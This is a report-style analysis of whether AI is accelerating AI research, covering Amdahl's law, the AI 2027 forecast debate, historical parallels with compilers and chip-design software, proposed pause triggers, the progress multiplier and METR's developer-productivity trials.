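Later work has not settled the question. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers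 an intelligence explosion?* takes the limited data to rule out an explosion from software advances alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model, so its estimates cannot show whether experiments would be a bottleneck.

Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Suppose training has two steps, each of which uses half of the computing power. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that step alone can't make training more than twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts that AI will cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it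 is good at and then stalls. A spurt can also end because a part has little room left for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes how AI could become far more capable than people within a few years. It estimates how long most of the remaining research would take without AI's help or more computing power, and its median estimates for the successive stages add up to well over a century. It then assumes that AI would speed up the research, by more than a thousandfold at the end, which shortens the total to a few years.

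*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a LessWrong post, objects that speedups this large require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the research. Under Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speedup is possible only if no more than 0.1% of the original work continues at its old pace. In a laboratory of 100 people, that is a tenth of one person's job. Developing a model also involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and the post also predicts that entirely new kinds of work will appear. One comment gives the example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI were superhuman at 190 of them but gave little help with the other ten, those ten would limit the overall speedup to a hundredfold at most.

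The forecast had already tried to answer this objection. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. Amdahl's law then allows at most twice as many experiments. But if AI also chose experiments that were each three times as valuable, progress would be six times as fast. This is a sound point about the law, which limits how quickly people can finish the same work but not how valuable their choice of work can be.

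The post replies that progress depends on many activities besides experiments, so it is not simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality. It also predicts that AI will learn to carry out experiments long before it learns to choose good ones. Claude's weakness at choosing goals partly supports this. The order is not strict, however. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites cases in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

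Much of the dispute was about definitions. The forecast's largest speedups come after it assumes a "superhuman AI researcher" exists, meaning a system that can do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Commenters pointed out that such a system must by definition be good at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. The post's author agreed that the objection mostly rested on a misunderstanding of these milestones. It is still unclear how long such a system would take to build, and a broader definition makes the milestone harder to reach. Amdahl's law applies until the system exists, and a pause trigger based on AI's share of research would have to fire before then.

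Once AI can do all the work, any remaining bottleneck must be something other than labour. One commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. A huge number of copies of the best mathematicians, each thinking a thousand times as fast, would probably make progress more than a thousand times as fast, but AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The commenter guessed that much better judgement and flawless execution could make the same computing power over 100 times as useful. The commenter extrapolated this from another guess, that the best employees of AI companies use computing power about ten times as well as the median employee.

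### What raises the ceiling

People who doubt that Amdahl's law will limit AI research give several reasons. Not all of them raise the ceiling, which is the output a laboratory could reach with unlimited AI labour. The table applies each reason to the example laboratory, with σ = 0 unless stated.

| Change | Ceiling | Output with 400 person-years of AI labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the 80 people whose work AI took over move to choosing and judging | 5, if they moved | 1 |
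| Half of them move | 5, if the rest moved | 3 |
| All of them move | 5 | 5 |
| Extra AI work can partly replace choosing and judging (σ = 0.5) | 25 | 5 |
| AI takes over half of the choosing and judging | 10 | 5 |
| AI's results need twice as much choosing and judging | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Moving people to the remaining tasks lets output keep growing until everyone has moved, but it does not raise the ceiling.

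Replacing scarce human work with abundant AI work raises the ceiling on the speedup. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is between 0 and 1, the ceiling is still finite, so the substitution only delays the point at which the remaining human work limits progress. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

Each time AI takes over a bottleneck task, the ceiling on the speedup rises. With σ at 0, halving the work that only people can do doubles the ceiling. Amdahl acknowledged that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a model in which progress can keep accelerating despite such bottlenecks if automation is fast enough, a condition that a later section examines. But it also points out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard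 to automate, or how much they will hold back the rest.

A much higher ceiling may not raise output at first. If AI took over half of the choosing and judging, the example laboratory would need 900 person-years of AI labour to reach its new ceiling of 10. If it had chips for only 400, its output would stay at 5, because the same AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

The value of f can also change because the work changes. Gustafson's team added work that could run in parallel, which made the sequential part a smaller share of the total. If the example laboratory did ten times as much coding and experimenting for each question, AI could do 800 of every 820 person-years, and the formula would give a maximum speedup of 41. That would be a real gain in research only if the extra experiments were as valuable as the original ones. Otherwise the laboratory is replacing judgement with experiments,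 and σ determines how much it gains.

The human work needed per unit of output can also grow, as when Anthropic found that human review had become its new constraint. If each unit in the example laboratory needed 40 person-years of choosing and judging instead of 20, the ceiling on the speedup would fall from 5 to 2.5, even though AI was still doing everything it had done before.

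## Compilers and chip-design software: nearly full automation without runaway progress

Amdahl's law describes a limit on how much a laboratory gains from automating part of its work, but not how fast people will raise that limit. Two older technologies offer some evidence about that speed. Compilers took over nearly all the writing of machine instructions, and design software took over most of the detailed drawing of computer chips. Both helped people build better versions of the same tools, yet neither led to runaway progress.

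### Fortran

A processor carries out only simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote nearly all of these instructions themselves. A compiler produces the instructions by translating a more convenient language, in which one line can stand for dozens of them.

IBM's Fortran was the first widely used compiler. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) estimated that planning, writing and debugging the program usually took over 90% of the time needed to solve a problem by computer. They aimed to cut coding and debugging time to less than a fifth of its previous level. Even if all the work in that 90% had taken a fifth as long, Amdahl's formula would give an overall speedup of only 3.6.

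They also described a programmer who wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Assuming eight-hour days, the compiler wrote 100% of the instructions but saved about 83% of the coding time. The compiler's developers chose this example, and the four hours exclude a one-day course and the time spent fixing an error.

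*The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports that earlier systems of this kind had made computers run five to ten times more slowly, so most programmers doubted that software could write efficient code. IBM released the Fortran compiler in April 1957. Its output was nearly as fast as handwritten code, and programmers quickly changed their minds. By autumn 1958, the compiler was producing more than half of the instructions for the roughly 66 computers of the model it supported.

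In 1954, Backus's team predicted that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. People still had to choose a method, express it in Fortran and find their mistakes.

Fortran also brought in people who would not otherwise have programmed. In a remark that achint quotes, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, said they made up 95% of the people who programmed in the early years. The figure is only an impression, but it suggests that making programming easier created more work for people.

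### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program, so people can write it in the language it translates. They have to produce the first version some other way, but each version can then compile the next, a process called bootstrapping. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of a compiler written in its own language, in 1954. The US Navy's electronics laboratory in San Diego built a compiler called NELIAC in 1958, and programmers used it to generate versions for several other computers, as *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961) reports.

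This is a real feedback loop, but it stops almost immediately. Suppose programmers improve a compiler so that the programs it produces run twice as fast. If they use it to compile itself, it will also run twice as fast, and the 47-statement job will compile in three minutes instead of six. Compiling it again will change nothing, because the same rules applied to the same text give the same result, so any further gain depends on someone thinking of a better rule.

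The gain is also in a step that was already short. Programming took four hours and compiling six minutes, so even an instant compiler would have made the job only 2.5% faster.

The writer Ted Chiang discusses bootstrapped compilers in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, reposted by United Photo Press World as *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves* (2021). A reply by cowtrix, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, accepts the analogy but argues that a feedback loop can be dangerous even if it is slow. Someone can hide malicious code in a compiler so that the compiler copies it into every later version of itself, and the machine code is too hard to analyse for anyone to be sure of finding it.

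### Chip design

Processor designers first decide what the processor should do. They then describe how data moves and changes at each tick of its clock, choose logic gates (tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros) to produce that behaviour, and arrange the gates and wires on the chip. They have to check every step, because fixing an error after manufacture is expensive.

In the 1970s, Intel's engineers did most of this with pencil and paper. Draftsmen turned the drawings into layouts, which computers stored and checked. For simpler circuits, IBM's engineers were already converting designs automatically into the patterns used in manufacturing by 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*.

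Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium had 3.1 million in 1993. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), who had all worked at Intel, write in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that the company could not have kept up by hiring more engineers. Intel instead adopted two kinds of software, partly developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Logic synthesis software converts a description of a circuit's behaviour into a network of gates. Placement and routing software then positions the gates and connects them.

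For the 486 processor of 1989, these tools produced the control circuits without hand-drawn schematics. People still laid out the arithmetic circuits by hand, because they could make them denser and faster than the tools could. A team of about 100 designed the chip, which had more than four times as many transistors as its predecessor.

On the Pentium, software handled the control circuits easily, and the bottleneck moved to the arithmetic circuits, which people still drew. Training and better drawing tools tripled the layout designers' productivity within weeks, but checking the whole design became harder as chips grew. An error in the Pentium's division circuits caused a business crisis for Intel, and simulations to find such errors came to use more than 80% of the computing power available to its designers. Logic designers' jobs also changed, and Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that they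 "have become programmers".

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that the chip industry published regularly, put numbers on these changes. According to ITRS's *Design* (2011), a designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million by 2009. A chip for a portable consumer device had about 49 million gates in 2011, so its design took about 41 person-years instead of the 12,000 it would have taken at the 1990 rate. ITRS estimated the cost of designing its hardware at $25.7 million, against $7.7 billion without the advances since 1993. The same comparison in ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) was $15 million against $342 million. (Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion for such a chip. Companies would have made simpler ones.)

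Yet the industry did not run out of design work, because the number of transistors that factories could put on a chip grew faster than designers' ability to use them. In 2011, ITRS described verification, the work of checking designs, as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions", with team sizes soaring. Writing software for the chips had also become a major cost.

### Chips that help design chips

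Intel's engineers designed the 486 on computers that used the 386, and the Pentium on computers that used the 486. They also pooled the company's workstations around the world so that engineers in one time zone could run simulations on machines in another. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) describes IBM doing much the same with its own workstations.

Their figures help explain why this loop did not keep accelerating. On one IBM workstation, a simulation of a processor with a million transistors ran at 350 clock cycles a second. A simulation of a system with eight newer processors, which had 128 million transistors in total, ran at 10 cycles a second. Engineers would have needed a workstation 35 times as fast to simulate the larger system at the old speed. Much of the extra speed of each generation of chips therefore went into checking the next, more complicated generation.

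The best long-run evidence on pace comes from the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed at about 35% a year, but would have become 18 times as fast if each unit of effort had remained as productive as it was in 1971.

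Bloom and colleagues calculated the 18-fold increase by dividing companies' research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so it includes spending on computers and software and is not a count of researchers. Counting companies' spending differently reduces the increase to as little as eightfold. Transistor counts also depend heavily on progress in manufacturing, which design software does not control. Progress might have slowed without the software, so the figures are compatible with a large benefit from automation, but they rule out the kind of accelerating growth that a pause trigger is meant to detect.

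### When a 90% trigger would have fired

Suppose regulators in 1990 had decided to pause chip development once software did 90% of the design work. They could have frozen the list of tasks as it stood that year and measured automation by the human time saved per gate:

share automated = 1 − (gates per designer-year in 1990 ÷ gates per designer-year now)

ITRS estimated that by 1997 each designer produced 40,000 gates a year, ten times the 1990 level. Software's share of the work would then have been 1 − 4,000/40,000, or 90%, and the trigger would have fired. By 2009 the share would have been 99.7%.

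But the largest jump, in 1997, came from reusing blocks of circuitry that people had already designed, and it is debatable whether that counts as automation. Other gains came from reorganising engineers' jobs and putting many identical processors on one chip. The gains from new design software and modelling methods multiply to a factor of five by 2005, which gives a share of 80%, and the trigger would not have been met by 2011.

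| What the regulator counts | Share by 2011 | Does a 90% trigger fire? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 1990 task list, with all gains in productivity | 99.7% | In 1997 |
| The 1990 task list, with gains from new software and modelling methods only | 80% | No |
| Only the tasks that people still do | 0% | Never |
| Spending on design software and designers | Below 35% | No |

The spending row uses ITRS's estimates for 1990. Per engineer, companies spent about $99,000 on design software and $182,000 on labour, so software made up 35% of the total. Pay then rose faster than the cost of software, so software's share fell while designers' productivity rose 300-fold.

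Counting running time would also have triggered a false alarm. If a team of 100 people worked 40 hours a week and used 1,000 workstations day and night, the machines would supply 98% of the combined hours. That is well above the 76% that OpenAI's agents supplied in August 2026.

For compilers, the result depends even more on which tasks are listed. If regulators in 1953 had listed only the writing of machine instructions, compilers' share would have passed 50% at Fortran's early users in 1958 and 90% across the industry decades ago. If the list had also included planning and debugging, weighted by hours, the trigger might never have fired, because people still did much of that work. If regulators had kept redrawing the list to include only what programmers still did, the share would have stayed at zero.

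Designers' productivity rose another 30-fold in the 12 years after 1997, but the number of transistors on a chip grew no faster than before. A pause triggered by the frozen list in 1997 would thus have stopped useful work when there was no runaway progress to prevent.

### How far the analogy holds

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) discusses the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel as a system that improves itself. Its people and computers design better chips, which make its computers better at design. Vinding points out that such loops have produced continued growth but hardly an abrupt explosion. The comparison with AI research is fair in several ways: the loops were real, the automated shares were high, and each success exposed another bottleneck. Programmers still had to specify what they wanted, chip designers had to verify what the tools produced, and factories had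 to make the chips. Anthropic's bottleneck has shifted from coding to human review, which fits the same pattern.

However, compilers and chip-design tools did fixed jobs. Compilers translated whatever programs they received, and logic synthesis turned hardware descriptions into gates, but neither could judge which programs would be useful or which processors were worth building. AI agents, though still weak at choosing goals, can already propose experiments and interpret results.

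The older tools also did not take on new tasks by themselves. At Intel, people had to invent a new tool for each task they automated. One tool mathematically compared hand-drawn circuits with their descriptions, which eliminated a lot of testing. But no tool took over the next step up, and Gelsinger and colleagues report that processor designers still began with the same kind of description they had used in the 1980s. A general AI model, by contrast, may become better at several remaining tasks at once. A compiler cannot devise a better way to compile, but Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve's improvements even extend to the training of the models it runs on.

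Design software also covered only part of the work of improving chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible loop in which AI does all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. That would include inventing new manufacturing methods, which Intel's design tools never did. Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research, and improved software can be used in further research without waiting for a factory. Intel, by contrast, aimed for a new processor every two years.

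Because of these differences, the two cases are weak evidence that AI cannot accelerate its own development, but they are much better evidence that automating a large share of the work does not prove it has.

### What would show that AI is different

The clearest sign that the history of compilers is a poor guide to AI would be AI taking over the work that people move to, without people having to build a new tool for each job. Fortran programmers moved from writing machine instructions to writing Fortran, and compilers never took over that job. AI would be following a different path if people at an AI company moved from coding to reviewing code, AI took over the reviewing a year later, and their next job lasted only six months. An auditor who tracks people's new tasks alongside a frozen list could also note when AI begins to do most of each new task.

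A rule could require AI to do both 90% of the frozen list and most of the work that people have taken up since. Compilers would not have met the second requirement. Chip-design software would have met it for some kinds of checking but not for verification as a whole. The rule's weakness is that it would trigger a pause later than the first requirement alone, perhaps when little human work remained.

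The pace of progress is a separate test. The chip industry needed far more research effort to sustain the same rate of growth. If AI progress accelerated with the same number of researchers and the same supply of computing power, AI would be having an effect that compilers and chip-design software never had.

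## The progress multiplier: measuring the speedup instead of the share

Chip designers became hundreds of times more productive while chips improved no faster than before. A regulator who wants to catch accelerating progress could therefore ignore who does the work and measure the pace. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI's help than it would without:

progress multiplier = rate of progress with AI's help ÷ rate of progress without it

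*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, applies this definition to algorithmic progress, which means finding better ways to turn computing power into capable models. It compares how fast the leading company would progress if it used AI freely with how fast it would progress if it were not allowed to use AI to speed up research. The company can't add much computing power in either case. If it would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5.

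Under the ban on AI, researchers may still run experiments on models and use them as fixed inputs to training, for example to generate synthetic data. They may not use AI to improve the training process, or to choose and carry out experiments. AI research would hardly be possible without these exceptions, but because of them the multiplier leaves out some of AI's help. A model that mainly contributed better training data might barely raise it.

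### The values in AI 2027

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best human AI researcher's work | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 |

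The first three systems must also be fast and efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, then estimated how much that would speed up research when experiments still take time to run. They thought the company could gain a factor of 1.5 to 3 by concentrating its chips on the most valuable project, 1.2 to 2 by running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 by catching bugs before they waste computing power, and 1.1 to 1.5 by running more elaborate experiments. They subtracted a little because copies of one AI share blind spots. Together these guesses gave a progress multiplier of 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

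The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and relied on two other methods:

- If everyone worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that each hour would then yield 22% as much progress, for a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it for lack of diversity. The result was 26.
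- In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine a company staffed by AI copies of its employees working 30 times as fast. Five answers about the resulting speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered overall progress, which also depends on larger training runs, and multiplied it by the same 2.5. The result was 24.

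The figures 26 and 24 both include the factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been estimated independently. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whom the forecasters describe as friends.

The value of 250 is based on the same survey, in which the typical answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's judgement about experiments instead of the median researcher's. The superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers. Since 3.25² is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. A further factor of eight gives 2,000. The values of 250 and 2,000 are little more than guesses, because they extrapolate from differences among people to systems far outside the human range.

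### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this approach with its AI Futures Model, which calculates the speedup instead of assigning one to each milestone. As AI becomes more capable, it automates more coding tasks. The model combines the resulting coding labour with the chips available for experiments, then multiplies by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This gives the research effort, which improves the software. Better software and larger training runs make AI more capable, and the cycle repeats.

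The new model also corrected a mistake in *AI 2027*'s model of how soon AI would automate coding. The older model implied that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. This correction and other changes, including a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding is fully automated, moved the median forecast for full automation three to five years later.

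Progress after that point also looked slower. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings became faster in 38% of simulations.

Later updates brought the dates forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" at mid-2028 as of April 2026, moved up from late 2029. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

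In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began basing their forecast mainly on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They extrapolated uplift minus 1, so that no speedup counts as zero. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The update also accounts for the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

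### From one person's uplift to overall progress

Uplift is the gain in one person's or one team's output, and several things make the progress multiplier smaller than uplift. Uplift itself depends on which work one compares. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. If AI halves the time a code change takes, the engineer still completes four documents a day but completes eight code changes instead of four.

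With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If people divide their time well, the gain in value is between these figures. Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation, because the result depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the ones they buy now.

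The gap widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. In another of METR's examples, AI makes code changes five times as fast, which gives an uplift of 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. The example laboratory always needs the same mix of work, so its two figures would be the same.

Counts of code offer another way to estimate uplift. Kwa (2026) assumes that research value depends on code and on everything else a researcher produces, and that AI speeds up only the code. In the simplest version,

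uplift = M^β

where M is how many times as much code the researcher produces, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M at 8, as Anthropic reported, and β at 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

The result barely changes if code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made coding 23 times as fast. If they are substitutes (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time coding, and the same rise means that AI has made it only 4.8 times as fast. Uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The effects nearly cancel because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4). But the calculation assumes that each line is worth as much as before and that people divide their time to get the most research done. Padded code or pointless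 programs would lower the true uplift.

The value of AI's help also depends on whether it is more like speeding up existing staff or adding new staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that speeding everyone up is worth much more than hiring proportionally more people. The example laboratory falls in between, because its total output rises more than the speed of each project does.

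Extra labour then has to be combined with computing power for experiments. A common formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1:

algorithmic progress = (research labour)^a × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − a)

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a function of this kind, in which automation multiplies research labour by the limit from Amdahl's law. For the example laboratory, that limit is five.

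If the laboratory's computing power stays fixed and labour and computing power matter equally (a = 0.5), five times the labour gives 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times the algorithmic progress.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and AI's help with research does not speed up that part. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, then

overall multiplier = (0.5 × 2.2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.6

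The laboratory therefore makes overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, despite having automated 80% of its old work. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the contribution of larger training runs at about half, while Redwood Research puts it at about a third. Redwood Research's best guess for a is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. These choices matter a great deal:

| Exponent on labour (a) | Algorithmic progress | Overall, if half comes from larger training runs | Overall, if a third does |
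| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If labour could not replace computing power at all (σ = 0), algorithmic progress would not speed up and every figure in the table would be 1. The evidence on σ is too weak to rule this out.

Different versions of this calculation give different estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Kwa estimates about 3.5, counting only algorithmic progress. Redwood Research also counts larger training runs and gets 5.3, and it believes the AI Futures Model would require about 8. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that uplift would have to be roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported, or about 40. It has not published the calculation. If progress is uplift raised to some power, Anthropic's figure implies a power of about 0.19, much lower than the others use. A trigger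 set at a multiplier of 2 could therefore fire at an uplift of 5 or of 40, depending on whose conversion is used.

### The case for the multiplier

AI's share of the example laboratory's research ranges from 7.4% of spending to 80% of human-equivalent time, depending on how it is measured. The multiplier does not depend on such choices because it compares results, regardless of who did the work. Nobody has to list tasks, divide the credit for a joint discovery or decide whether an unnecessary dashboard counts as research.

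The progress multiplier also reflects bottlenecks. If people had to spend an hour supervising every ten hours of AI work, as in an earlier example, AI's share of the hours would barely change, but the overall multiplier would fall from 1.6 to 1.4. A shortage of chips would also lower the multiplier, without necessarily changing AI's share of the work.

Shares are also hard to interpret near the top of the scale. Under the example laboratory's assumptions, overall progress is 1.2 times as fast with 50% of tasks automated, 2.1 times as fast with 90%, and 5.5 times as fast with 99%. Redwood Research argues that a speedup is hard to infer from the share of work AI does, and that AI doing 90% of the work may be far less useful than everyone working ten times as fast.

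The multiplier is meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at these companies do to make AI better at AI research, as one of the forecasters explained in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. An unexpected bottleneck anywhere in that work would therefore lower the true multiplier, and a forecaster who overlooked it would overstate the speedup.

### Nobody observes the world without AI

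A company that uses AI cannot observe how fast it would work without it. Experiments can compare people with and without AI on particular tasks, but they are becoming harder to run. In one such experiment, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most.

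Asking people to imagine working without AI is easier but unreliable. In a study from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report by METR (2026).

Supporters of the measure reply that careful surveys would still be useful. Redwood Research would ask employees who have thought about the subject how much faster everyone would have to work, with no AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. It would prefer an outside organisation to run the survey. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead add that even biased answers can reveal a trend. If staff always report three times the multiplier's true excess over 1, the reported excess still doubles at the same rate as the true one. That is a good reason to use surveys in forecasting, but it helps less with a pause trigger, which depends on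 whether the multiplier has reached a certain level.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining a company with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a company with many fast AI researchers to make much more. The comparison is useful because people have some experience of understaffed teams. However, losing labour can slow progress much more than gaining it speeds progress up, as it would in the example laboratory.

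### A moving baseline

"Without AI" can mean several things. Anthropic's survey compared its model with no AI assistance. Redwood Research would also accept AI from 2020 as the baseline, and *Takeoff Forecast* excludes only systems from after 2024. The choice hardly mattered when AI gave little help. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives a starting multiplier of about 1.1, whether the comparison is with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or with essentially no AI. The choice matters more as models improve. If a company compared each new model only with the last, it could report a multiplier of 1.3 five times while research became 3.7 times as fast.

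Researchers who have not written code by hand for two years might also be slow to start again, and a company that relies on AI may hire fewer researchers. Both would make AI look more valuable even if it had not improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by imagining a company without AI whose workforce has kept growing at its historical rate and whose new staff have had time to settle in. This keeps the baseline steady but makes the comparison even more hypothetical.

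Forecasts can go wrong in a similar way. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that the current pace of progress was what people would have achieved without AI. Once AI contributes noticeably to that pace, adding its expected contribution to the current pace counts some of its help twice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead dropped the assumption because it would have made them forecast progress that was too fast.

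### Late warnings

Researchers can see how much a model helped them only after they have used it, put their discoveries into its successor, and trained and tested that successor. Anthropic wrote of its attempt to track progress through test scores that "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Any AI help behind the improvement visible in Mythos Preview came from earlier models.

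The delay could be a serious problem if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its median forecast has the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 in about four months and reaching 250 about four months later. A figure six months out of date would leave out most of that increase.

Redwood Research thinks the lag should make people more worried when a speedup appears. If weaker models have already accelerated research, the newest one will probably accelerate it more. Measuring staff uplift would also give an earlier signal than waiting for better models, but it would rely on disputed formulas to convert uplift into progress.

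Fast progress can also come from computing power, which the multiplier leaves out. Kwa considers a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. The multiplier for algorithmic progress would be 2, but total research input would be 5.1 times as large as without the uplift or the added computing power. Leaving out computing power is correct for a regulator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development, but someone worried about having too little time to test new systems would care about the whole increase.

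### A constant multiplier is not self-acceleration

With a multiplier of 3, a laboratory makes progress three times as fast as its people could from the same starting point. The next improvements may still be harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before:

| Doubling of software efficiency | People alone | Constant multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 3, then 9, then 27 |
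| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 24 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| Third | 48 months | 16 months | 1.8 months |

The constant multiplier of 3 saves years, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. Self-acceleration requires the multiplier to grow faster than the difficulty of the research, as it does in the last column. In this example, the multiplier has to more than double each time software efficiency doubles.

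Supporters of the multiplier can answer that a constant value of 3 would still be dangerous, since three years of progress would arrive in the first year. They can also track the multiplier over time, as the AI Futures Model does, and look for a rise that outpaces the growing difficulty. This requires estimates accurate enough to detect a doubling. In spring 2026, estimates of staff uplift at Anthropic alone ranged from about 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) to 4 (the company's survey).

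## Has AI sped up AI research? The measurements so far

The estimates of staff uplift at Anthropic all relied on somebody's judgement. A randomised trial avoids this by timing people on tasks where they are allowed to use AI and on tasks where they are not. METR has completed one such trial and attempted another.

### METR's randomised trials

Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were good tools for the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it was saving them about a fifth of their time. This gap is the average overestimate of 40 percentage points mentioned in the previous section.

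Those models are long out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a new trial that began in August 2025 and used the latest tools. The trial included 47 new developers and 10 from the original group.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
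| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

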